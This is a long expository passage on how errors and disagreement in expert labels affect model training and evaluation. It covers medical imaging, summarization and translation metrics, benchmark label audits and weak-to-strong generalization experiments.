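In 2021 a team of American researchers tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores for one knee from an X-ray alone. They trained it on about 25,000 examples from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients in the test group reported pain 10.6 points worse than others on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 percent of it. Among patients with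 the same predicted pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's prediction accounted for 43 percent of it (95 percent confidence interval, 33 to 56 percent).

A model that imitated the radiologists' grades perfectly would have accounted for the same 9 percent as the grades did. Asking more radiologists to use the same scale would probably have changed little, because the scale seems to leave out something that causes pain. What it leaves out remains unknown, because the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network was using.

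The network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it was not just recognising race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of target. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

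The network left more than half of the gap unexplained and accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grade. The researchers also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other findings alongside the pain, so it learned partly from the radiologists. The experiment is good evidence that the standard grade misses something in the image, but it doesn't show that patients would do better if surgeons relied on the network.

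### Outcomes instead of opinions

A patient's outcome can be a better training target than an expert's grade because it doesn't depend on which signs the expert knows to look for. Outcomes such as pain are noisy, since a patient's mood or a bad night's sleep can affect the pain score. But a network given only the X-ray can't predict a bad night's sleep, so that kind of variation tends to average out over thousands of patients.

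That reasoning fails if an outside cause of pain is linked to something visible in the image. For example, if clinics in poorer areas used older X-ray machines, a network could learn to predict pain from how those machines' images look. The knee researchers checked whether their network relied on features specific to one clinic and found no sign of it.

Treatment causes a harder problem, since a patient who survives intensive care only because of a drug gets the same label, "left alive", as one who was never in danger. A model trained on these labels may rate patients like the first as low-risk, which is true only while doctors keep giving them the drug. Doctors also decide when to discharge patients, so using discharge time as a target reintroduces expert judgement.

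*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a correct prediction does harm. Doctors have been giving every patient with a certain cancer a treatment with severe side effects. It helps patients with fast-growing tumours but not those with slow-growing ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 percent of treated patients with slow-growing tumours survive two years, compared with 50 percent of those with fast-growing tumours. A model trained on these outcomes correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse.

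The hospital wants to treat fewer people, so it reserves the treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome. Patients with slow tumours still get a treatment they don't need. Those with fast tumours lose one that was helping them, and their survival falls to, say, 20 percent. The two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, which would look like a success in a routine accuracy check. The hospital needed to know how much each patient would gain from treatment, which past outcomes can't show directly if every patient received it.

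### Is disagreement noise or information?

Voting or discussion can settle disagreement between experts, but Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that developers often throw away information when they reduce several people's labels to one. Plank separates errors, such as slips of attention, from cases where annotators did their best and more than one answer is plausible, and acknowledges that telling the two apart remains an open problem. The essay is mainly about language, where a question like "Is this comment toxic?" may have no single right answer.

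One way to keep the disagreement is to train on soft labels, which record the share of experts who chose each answer. If two of three pathologists choose grade 3 and one chooses grade 4, the target is two thirds grade 3 and one third grade 4. A model trained on such targets learns to spread probability across several answers where the experts were divided.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on soft labels with training on majority votes, using three general collections of images and text. Soft labels brought the models' predictions 32 percent closer to the spread of human answers, which is unsurprising because the models were trained to match that spread. Accuracy is a fairer test, and models trained on soft labels were more accurate on one collection (55.3 percent against 51.8) and tied on the other two.

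For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 pathologists and had three of them mark each of 1,015 tissue images. The pathologists outlined specific features, such as poorly formed glands. Each feature belongs to one of three broader Gleason patterns, which indicate how aggressive the cancer is. The pathologists often disagreed about the features. In nearly 14 percent of the tissue area, no feature had a majority, so training on majority votes meant discarding that area.

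The researchers trained models on the detailed features and then measured how well the results matched the pathologists' broader patterns. With one standard training method, soft labels scored 0.625 and majority votes 0.168, on a measure of overlap that gives rare patterns the same weight as common ones. When they trained directly on the broader patterns, where a majority existed for 98 percent of the area, the two approaches did about equally well. Soft labels thus helped most where the experts disagreed most. (The pathologists could see an existing Gleason score while they worked, which probably increased their agreement on the broader patterns.)

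Even with soft labels, the model never ranked some of the rarest features first. These included dead tissue inside glands, an important warning sign that usually only one of the three pathologists had marked. The model still gave such features some probability, so a display that showed more than the top answer could alert a doctor to them.

Datasets labelled by experts rarely have more than a few labels per case, and three votes give only a rough estimate of how the whole profession would divide. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) used everyday photographs to compare training on the individual votes in turn with training on the share of votes each label received. Training on individual votes produced better models when each image had few votes, but the two methods did equally well when each image had many.

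Whether a model should learn from experts' disagreement depends on its cause. In *CheXthought* (2026), radiologists reading the same chest X-rays agreed with a kappa of 0.60 on lung lesions but only 0.23 on "pleural other", a catch-all category for several changes in the lining of the lungs. The paper attributes the low agreement to the vague category, and a clearer definition would fix this better than a soft label.

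Experts also disagree because information is missing, which developers can address. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI system's answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. However, these flaws in the questions accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained.

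Experts sometimes want different things. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists agreed poorly, and least on suicide and self-harm. On some questions, one rated the replies consistently lower than another, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. An average of their ratings may describe a reply that none of them would recommend. The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each approach is. Borgohain and Mariathas found much smaller differences between individual physicians, perhaps because the physicians in their study answered yes or no to specific criteria.

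These cases call for different treatment. If only one of three retina specialists sees a microaneurysm that is really there, a majority vote records it as absent. A soft label gives it a probability of one third, which keeps the evidence but understates it, and a discussion may establish that it is present. The psychiatrists could not settle their differences by looking again, so a developer has to choose one approach or build a model that can represent several. Neither method would have helped with the knee X-rays, because soft labels made from grades on the same scale would miss whatever the scale misses.

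Current language models seldom reflect disagreement among experts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put clinical decisions to a panel of physicians, who often disagreed, and asked each model about every case ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases, and its answers varied no more on cases where the physicians disagreed. Someone who repeated a question to check the answer would usually get the same one, even when doctors disagreed.

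## How do flawed references distort the measurement of models?

Developers usually test a model against labels or summaries from the same experts who supplied its training examples. If those experts tend to make a certain mistake, it appears in both the training examples and the reference answers. A model that repeats the mistake then scores higher than one that avoids it.

### How wrong labels change a score

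Suppose a test asks whether each X-ray shows a fracture. Call the model's true accuracy a and the share of wrong test labels e, and assume at first that the wrong labels have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. The model's answer matches the label if both are right. It also matches if both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The measured score is therefore

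score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 98 percent of the time scores 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10, or 88.4 percent. This score is far too low, but the same formula applies to every model, so the better of two models still scores higher. Its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. Here that factor is 0.8, so the lead shrinks by a fifth and developers need a larger test to detect it.

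Suppose a rival model has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes. In a test of 100 X-rays with 10 wrong labels, it repeats 8 of the wrong labels and gets 88 of the other 90 cases right. It scores 96 percent, although it is right in only 90 cases (the 88, plus the 2 where it departed from a wrong label). Developers who relied on the score would choose it over the model that is right 98 percent of the time.

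More generally, let r be the share of wrong labels that a model repeats. Each wrong label that it repeats earns an undeserved point, and each one that it departs from costs a deserved point, so

score = true accuracy + e(2r − 1)

For two models A and B, this gives

score of B − score of A = (accuracy of B − accuracy of A) + 2e(r of B − r of A)

In the example, A repeats 2 percent of the wrong labels and B repeats 80 percent. The last term is 2 × 0.10 × 0.78, or 15.6 points, which turns B's real deficit of 8 points into a lead of 7.6. If only 3 percent of labels were wrong, the term would still be 4.7 points. A model can learn to repeat systematic errors but not random slips, so a test with a few systematic errors can mislead developers more than a test with many random ones.

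Developers can sometimes spot the problem if they know e, the share of labels that are wrong, which they can estimate by having experts recheck a sample. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, a model that scores 96 percent must have repeated at least 6 of every 10 wrong labels. Solving the first formula for a gives this model a "true accuracy" of (0.96 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 107.5 percent, which is impossible, so its mistakes can't be independent of the labellers'.

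### News references that readers rated below the models

Summaries have no single right answer, but a metric that counts words shared with a reference can similarly give higher scores to summaries that repeat the reference's faults. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate the references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum alongside model summaries. They used 100 articles from each collection, and three workers rated each summary. The table gives some of the XSum results.

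| Summary | Share rated faithful | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| XSum's own reference | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned on XSum | 0.58 | 3.89 |
| Instruct Davinci, five references in the prompt | 0.77 | 4.33 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.97 | 4.28 |

Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its two rows differ only in the prompt, so the fall from 0.97 to 0.77 is good evidence that the references made it less faithful. BRIO is a different model, and its low score could also have other causes.

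Zhang and colleagues then compared how ROUGE-L and the workers ranked the models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. For faithfulness on XSum, tau was −0.27. Ignoring ties, ROUGE-L scored the more faithful of two models higher only about 37 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. On CNN/DailyMail, where workers rated 84 percent of the references faithful, tau was 0.54, meaning the rankings agreed on about 77 percent of pairs. Newer metrics that compare meanings instead of exact words also had negative correlations with faithfulness on XSum.

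Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 an article to write new reference summaries of about 50 words for 50 articles from each collection. Annotators rated 93 percent of a sample of these summaries faithful. When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L for XSum with the new references, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive. The freelancers had also read the complete BBC articles, including the opening sentence that XSum removes, so some of the improvement may come from access to that sentence rather than from better writing.

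Even good references favour one way of writing. Readers who compared the freelancers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's preferred each about equally often, but individual readers consistently preferred one or the other. The stretches of text that the model copied from the article averaged 12 words, while the freelancers' averaged 2. A metric that used the freelancers' summaries as references would lower the model's score for a style that many readers liked.

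### Accurate translations that favoured the wrong systems

Professional translators produced a similar effect without making mistakes. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied translations of English news into German. BLEU, the usual metric, measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a reference. The researchers tested three versions of a translation system. The first had learned only from pairs of English and German texts. The second passed its output through another model that made the German more natural. The third had also trained on German texts that a model had translated back into English.

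| Measure | Paired texts only | Output made more natural | Back-translated texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (out of 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, better of two standard translations for each sentence | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, BLEU gave its highest score to the system that people rated lowest. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to how translators work: they tend to translate phrase by phrase and keep the English word order, so their German reads slightly like English. A system that does the same shares more phrases with the reference. In the output of the system that won a 2019 translation contest, the phrase that matched the standard reference most often, 28 times, was the German for "he said" with its punctuation.

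The researchers therefore asked linguists to paraphrase the reference as much as possible without changing its meaning. BLEU scores dropped sharply because few phrases still matched, but the remaining matches were more informative, such as the strength of an earthquake. BLEU now ranked the three systems as people did, but its scores for them differed by only 0.4 points, so this result alone could be luck. But across all 22 systems in the contest, Kendall's tau between BLEU and human ratings also rose, from 0.72 to 0.79.

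Accuracy didn't explain which references worked best. People rated the paraphrases lower for accuracy (81.8) than the original reference (85.3). Choosing the better of two professional translations for each sentence raised the rating to 92.8, but BLEU still ranked the three systems wrongly. Letting a system match either translation hardly helped, evidently because both translators had the same habits. Developers who collect several expert-written summaries per source could have the same problem if the experts all learned to write the same way.

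Something similar may happen in medicine and law. Readers in the patient-summary experiment preferred a different model from the one that scored highest on ROUGE. In *Legal Case Document Summarization*, law practitioners compared summaries of Indian court cases and often preferred the output of simple programs to that of trained models with higher ROUGE scores. The trained models could have picked up the references' style, their faults or both, and either would have raised their ROUGE scores.

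### Wrong labels in standard tests

Audits of test labels show how often the conditions for a false ranking occur. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten popular collections of images, text and sound. They used a trained model to flag unlikely-looking labels, then generally had five crowd workers review each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, with rates ranging from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to 10 percent for quick sketches.

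An estimated 6 percent or so of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, had problems. This estimate was too low because the workers had seen only flagged images. Experts who reviewed a sample of the other images found problems with 16 percent of the labels, which raised the total to about 20 percent. In more than half of the problem cases in that sample, two labels were correct for the same photograph.

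Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 ImageNet photographs for which workers had agreed on a different label. On these photographs, NASNet, a large model, ranked first at matching the original labels but 29th at matching the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. NASNet was repeating the labellers' errors, like the rival in the X-ray example. These photographs made up only 2.9 percent of the test, too few to lower NASNet's overall rank. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if such photographs made up 9 percent, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50.

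The reversal in rankings is probably exaggerated. The program used ResNet-50's predictions to flag suspicious labels and suggest replacements, and a correction counted only if the workers agreed with the suggested label. This selection favours models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to 2nd.

Northcutt and colleagues could not tell how the larger models came to share the labellers' errors. The models may have learned them from training labels with the same faults. Developers may also have spent years keeping the designs that scored best on this test, including designs that were good at predicting its errors. In that case, wrong test labels can influence models that never trained on them.

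### Exams that experts wrote for models

Experts have since written much harder tests specifically for AI, and these contain errors too. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. The final version has 2,500, according to Scale AI, one of the two organisations that created it.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 percent of them (±3.7 points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

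An answer that contradicts published papers isn't necessarily wrong, because the papers can also be mistaken. Phan and colleagues later reported from their own check that experts disagreed with 18 percent of the answers in a health-focused part of the exam, or 25 percent under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. Even the lowest of these figures is high enough to affect how people should read a score.

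When a question has many possible answers, a mistaken model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the reference, so the second term in the earlier formula is close to zero and the score is close to a(1 − e). If 18 percent of reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 82 percent. If 29 percent are wrong, it scores about 71 percent. A model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong answers, perhaps because the published questions were in its training data.

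FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the exam. The organisers of a test like this want questions that models can't answer, and a wrong reference answer makes a question look impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong reference answers. The organisers discard the 80 percent of sound questions that models solve. They keep the other 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent.

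Wrong reference answers also distort Scale AI's measure of calibration, which compares each model's stated confidence with how often it is right. If a model is 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time, but 18 percent of the reference answers are wrong, it appears to be right only 78 percent of the time and looks overconfident when it isn't. This can't explain the first results on the exam, when models were right less than 10 percent of the time and had calibration errors above 80 percent. But for a model that answers most questions correctly, faulty references could explain much of its apparent overconfidence.

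FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a guide to how the company tests models, now lists the original exam among its older evaluations. The company's main index uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions.

Mathematics tests also contain errors, even though mathematicians can in principle settle whether an answer is right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 the organisation released an update to address errors in 42 percent of the problems. An error in a problem does not always make its answer wrong, so this figure can't be used as e in the formula. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who spends less time than that can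 easily miss a mistake.

### Scoring against the source

Developers can avoid relying on a bad reference by checking a summary against its source, but they then depend on the checker. *Legal Case Document Summarization* tried this with SummaC, a program that estimates how well a document supports its summary. On a scale where 1 means full support, SummaC gave the official summaries average scores of 0.485 for Indian cases and 0.367 for UK Supreme Court cases. The researchers found such low scores implausible for expert-written summaries. They suspected that SummaC did badly because it lacked training on legal text, and they left its scores out of their results.

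They may well be right, since UK judgments are long and their official summaries rephrase them freely. But some of the summaries could contain unsupported statements, and the program's scores can't distinguish these from the program's own failures. To tell them apart, a lawyer would have to compare a sample of the summaries with the judgments.

Source-based scoring also handles hidden context differently. If a radiologist correctly writes that a shadow is "unchanged" and the checker has only the new image, it counts the word as unsupported. This is unfair to the radiologist but right for a model that had only the same image. A check for unsupported statements can't detect omissions, because a summary of one sentence copied from the source would pass.

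Another approach is to have a language model judge the output against a description of good work. For *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) collected briefs that lawyers had filed with the US Supreme Court and treated each section's heading as a summary of the argument below it. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rate the headings from 1 to 5, using instructions based on guides to legal writing. The lawyers' headings averaged about 3.4, and GPT-4o's averaged 4.3. The researchers removed about 43 percent of the examples from this part of their final collection because o3-mini had rated the lawyers' headings 3 or lower.

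This removes weak references only if the judge can recognize good legal writing. It often gave the lawyers lower scores for unpersuasive phrasing, which is partly a matter of taste. OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-4o, so the two models may favor similar phrasing that the lawyers don't. Human raters couldn't settle this, because they often disagreed and some appeared to have used AI to write their explanations. One of the paper's authors, who had a relevant background, then reviewed the ratings and found the judge more reliable than the human raters. This supports the judge somewhat, but a lawyer outside the project would have been a better check.

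### Judges that rely on the reference

Many language-model judges still compare the output with an expert's answer. For HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis uses a model to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. Since the judge's task is to compare answers with the reference and not to check the reference itself, a wrong reference affects the score just as it would with a simple program.

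A judge of longer texts could in theory notice a bad reference, but only if it has the source. The judge used by Rolshoven and colleagues saw the official Swiss headnotes but not the decisions they summarised. Rolshoven and colleagues argue that its completeness rating can stand in for a fact check, because it penalises every departure from the headnote.

That holds only when the official headnote is correct and complete. In the invented landlord case, the headnote reads "Landlords are liable for defects" and omits the court's two conditions. If a model adds them, a judge without the opinion can't verify them and should treat them as unsupported. A more capable judge would have the same problem without the opinion.

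Rolshoven and colleagues chose DeepSeek V3 as the judge partly because they were not testing it, since a model may favour its own output. However, the top-scoring model, DeepSeek-R1, comes from the same company. Its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 1 point, less than the standard error of either score, so even a slight preference could have decided first place.

A judge that has the source, or knows the subject well, may overrule a wrong reference. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having the judge mark the same answers twice, once with a correct reference and once with a deliberately altered one. Neither Rolshoven and colleagues nor Woo and colleagues ran this test, so their results don't show how often a judge defers to a faulty reference.

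The test would also have to count how often the judge rejects a correct reference. Suppose 10 of 100 references are wrong and the judge follows 5 of them. If it also rejects 2 percent of the 90 correct ones, it works from a wrong answer in about 7 cases, compared with 10 if it had accepted every reference. If it rejects 6 percent, the total rises above 10.

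## Can a model become more accurate than the experts it learned from?

A model can become more accurate than the experts it learned from when their errors are random, as in the earlier example with five tumour grades. Real experts also make systematic errors, so how much more accurate a model can become depends on the mix of random and systematic errors, and on what the model learned before it was trained on the experts' work.

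### Reasons for hope and for doubt

If a hundred radiologists each miss a few different fractures, their combined labels still show what a fracture looks like. A model can learn from all hundred, which no single radiologist can do. A language model has also trained on an enormous amount of text before it sees its first expert-written target. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that the targets then only have to bring out an ability the model already has, rather than teach it the task.

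*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a model that is 60 percent accurate can learn from a teacher that is 70 percent accurate and end up 75 percent accurate. The paper attributes this to differences in their knowledge, which let the student keep its own right answers and add some of the teacher's. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically that this can happen in a simple model, where the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and draws on its pretraining for the hard ones.

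A model may not become more accurate than the experts it learned from, because training rewards it for predicting what they wrote, including their mistakes. A more capable model could even be less accurate, because it is better at predicting what an expert would say, even when the expert would be wrong.

If the hopeful view is right, students should usually beat their teachers, and stronger students should do so by a wider margin. If the doubters are right, that advantage should shrink when the teacher's errors are easy to predict and when training goes on for longer. The experiments mostly suggest that both views are right, but about different errors.

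### Weak models in place of experts

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used small models in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

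gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (same model trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 percent and the comparison model 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the comparison model. A student that copied its teacher exactly would also be right 60 percent of the time and recover none of it.

The student models were more accurate than their teachers in almost every test. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 with a teacher roughly as capable as GPT-2 typically closed about half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, students could close more than 40 percent of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people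 had preferred, students closed only about 10 percent.

Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the teacher's label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80.

The students copied some errors, though. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if students and teachers shared some wrong answers. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its teacher, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Yet larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones, as the hopeful view predicts.

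That last result may not hold for human experts. GPT-4's pretraining text was full of human writing, so it was trained extensively to predict what people write and very little to predict what small models produce. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be much easier for future models to imitate. GPT-4's pretraining text also probably contained questions like those in the tests, which would have made the right answers easier to recall.

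### Equally accurate labels with different errors

In further experiments, Burns and colleagues held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed only the pattern of errors. The student became much more accurate than its labels when they were flipped at random, but hardly improved on them when they came from a simple classifier it could reproduce exactly. In the most extreme version, they added the teacher's answer to every question, which made it trivial to copy. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent, and was only about 5 percent even with the confidence term.

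Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a similar comparison on models with no pretraining. Each mathematics problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that had learned only how often correct and wrong solutions appeared would give the correct one 50 percent of the combined probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0 percent. When all the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8 percent, so the correct solution had no advantage.

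Smaller models didn't favour the truth even over random errors. A single false rule was an exception in that it did lose to the correct answer, and Krestnikov could not explain why. In larger models, with up to three billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from 55 to 43 percent when the model could predict which wrong answer the text would give. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar result for addition problems, where models trained on a model's own biased answers did worse than models trained on random labels of comparable accuracy.

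Errors can also be concentrated in one group of cases. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied this using imbalanced sets of photographs, such as one in which few birds appear against an untypical background. When the teacher had learned from imbalanced data, the student still outperformed it if the student's own photographs had the same imbalance, but a more balanced set reduced the student's gain. This is probably because a balanced set contains more of the pictures the teacher is bad at, so more of its labels are wrong in the same way. In the paper's mathematical model, the gain can vanish even with unlimited labels. Something similar could happen in medicine if specialists who have seen few patients of one kind label a balanced collection, but the study didn't test this.

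Opposite biases don't necessarily cancel in writing either. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on political articles with slants from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. An automatic judge rated the model even-handed in 82.0 percent of tests before this training and 49.8 percent after it. A model predicting a number can settle between two biased values, but each article it writes can still lean one way. When the researchers named the slant in each training prompt and later asked for an unbiased article, the figure was 64.8 percent. With randomly assigned slant labels it was 49.4 percent, so the model had used the information in the correct labels. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

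Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out when a student beats its teacher, for a simple class of learning methods and with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that it can't represent, and so filters out:

teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

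student's error = inherited part + A

Here A is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. The student is more accurate than its teachers exactly when the filtered part is larger than A. In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Developers therefore can't judge how well a model will do from the experts' accuracy or their agreement with one another, and need at least some labels that they know to be correct.

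### Using what the model already knows

Models can now correct some of the human labels that earlier systems learned from. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that decide which meaning a word has in a sentence. Standard systems had stayed at 79 to 83 percent accuracy for a decade. The researchers had a leading language model relabel SemCor, the usual training collection, and retrained three of these systems on the new labels without changing anything else. Their scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled.

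Human labels can also limit a capable model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which pretrained models do far better than people. Five annotators produced perfectly consistent labels, but only 60 percent of those on the test set were right. Prompting a model with human labels failed to bring out its ability. The same paper describes a task where the model's own knowledge doesn't help. The researchers decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, which a model asked only which poem was better had no way to infer. Models still have to learn an expert's private conventions or a hospital's local rules from people for the same reason.

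Several methods try to draw out a model's knowledge of what is true without using labels for the task. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found none that worked reliably. When the task was to sort public statements by accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead, because that feature was more prominent inside the model.

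The best recent result with weak labels came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model to teach a model eight times its size to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Within five days, nine Claude agents found a method that recovered 97 percent. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how each attempt scored against the correct labels. A developer whose only labels come from fallible experts can't check attempts this way. Another of the agents' methods recovered 78 percent, but it added only half a point when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, and that gain could have been chance.

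### Clinicians compare models with clinicians

In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues tested eight models on radiology reports, patients' questions, hospital progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 did best when its prompt included as many examples of expert-written summaries as would fit. Ten physicians then compared its summaries with the experts' for 100 cases from each task except the conversations, without knowing who had written which. They rated 45 percent of the pairs as equivalent and preferred GPT-4's summary in 36 percent and the expert's in 19 percent. GPT-4's summaries were more complete on all three tasks, although about the same length as the experts'.

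The researchers also counted how many summaries contained each of three kinds of error.

| Error | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Getting a stated fact wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Adding something the source doesn't support | 5% | 12% |

Some of the experts' errors were plain mistakes, such as writing "right" for "left". In one problem list, an expert included a urinary tract infection that wasn't in the notes, and the physician reading it assumed the model had made it up. But the last row is probably unfair to the experts, because some of their additions may have been true and come from hidden context, such as the image itself.

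The result is good evidence that a model can make fewer unsupported statements than the people who wrote its example summaries. It is weaker evidence about what a model learns from those summaries, because most of GPT-4's ability came from pretraining and the examples served only as a guide.

Later comparisons are mixed. In the patient-summary experiment described earlier, annotators rated GPT-4's summaries above the doctors' on all five measures. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025), physicians assessed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. The overall ratings were about equal, but the model's summaries were less comprehensive and averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the doctors'. The records of a whole hospital stay are much longer than the texts in the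 2023 study, which may explain the difference. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Shared omissions

A model's summary can win such a comparison and still have the experts' omissions. Suppose the next doctor needs ten facts from a record. The expert's summary gives five, and the model's gives the same five plus one more. The model's is more complete, but both leave out the same four facts, one of which might be that the patient takes a blood thinner. Van Veen and colleagues asked readers which summary captured the important information more completely, which gave them no way to report what was missing from both. A pair rated equivalent might be two complete summaries or two with the same gap. The error counts don't show shared omissions either, because all three kinds of error concern what a summary contains.

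The readers were also physicians, who may not notice when a summary lacks something that physicians rarely write down. The examples in GPT-4's prompt also showed it what experts leave out. In one case, GPT-4 listed low blood pressure and anaemia, which the expert had missed, but omitted the patient's history of high blood pressure. Finding omissions that both summaries share requires a list of what the reader needs, drawn up from the full record before anyone looks at either summary.

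### Learning from judgements

Most people can recognise a better summary more easily than they can write one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this to get past the quality of their targets, which were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They showed people two summaries of a post and asked which was better. A second model, called a reward model, learned to give each summary a score r so that the scores predicted the choices:

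probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

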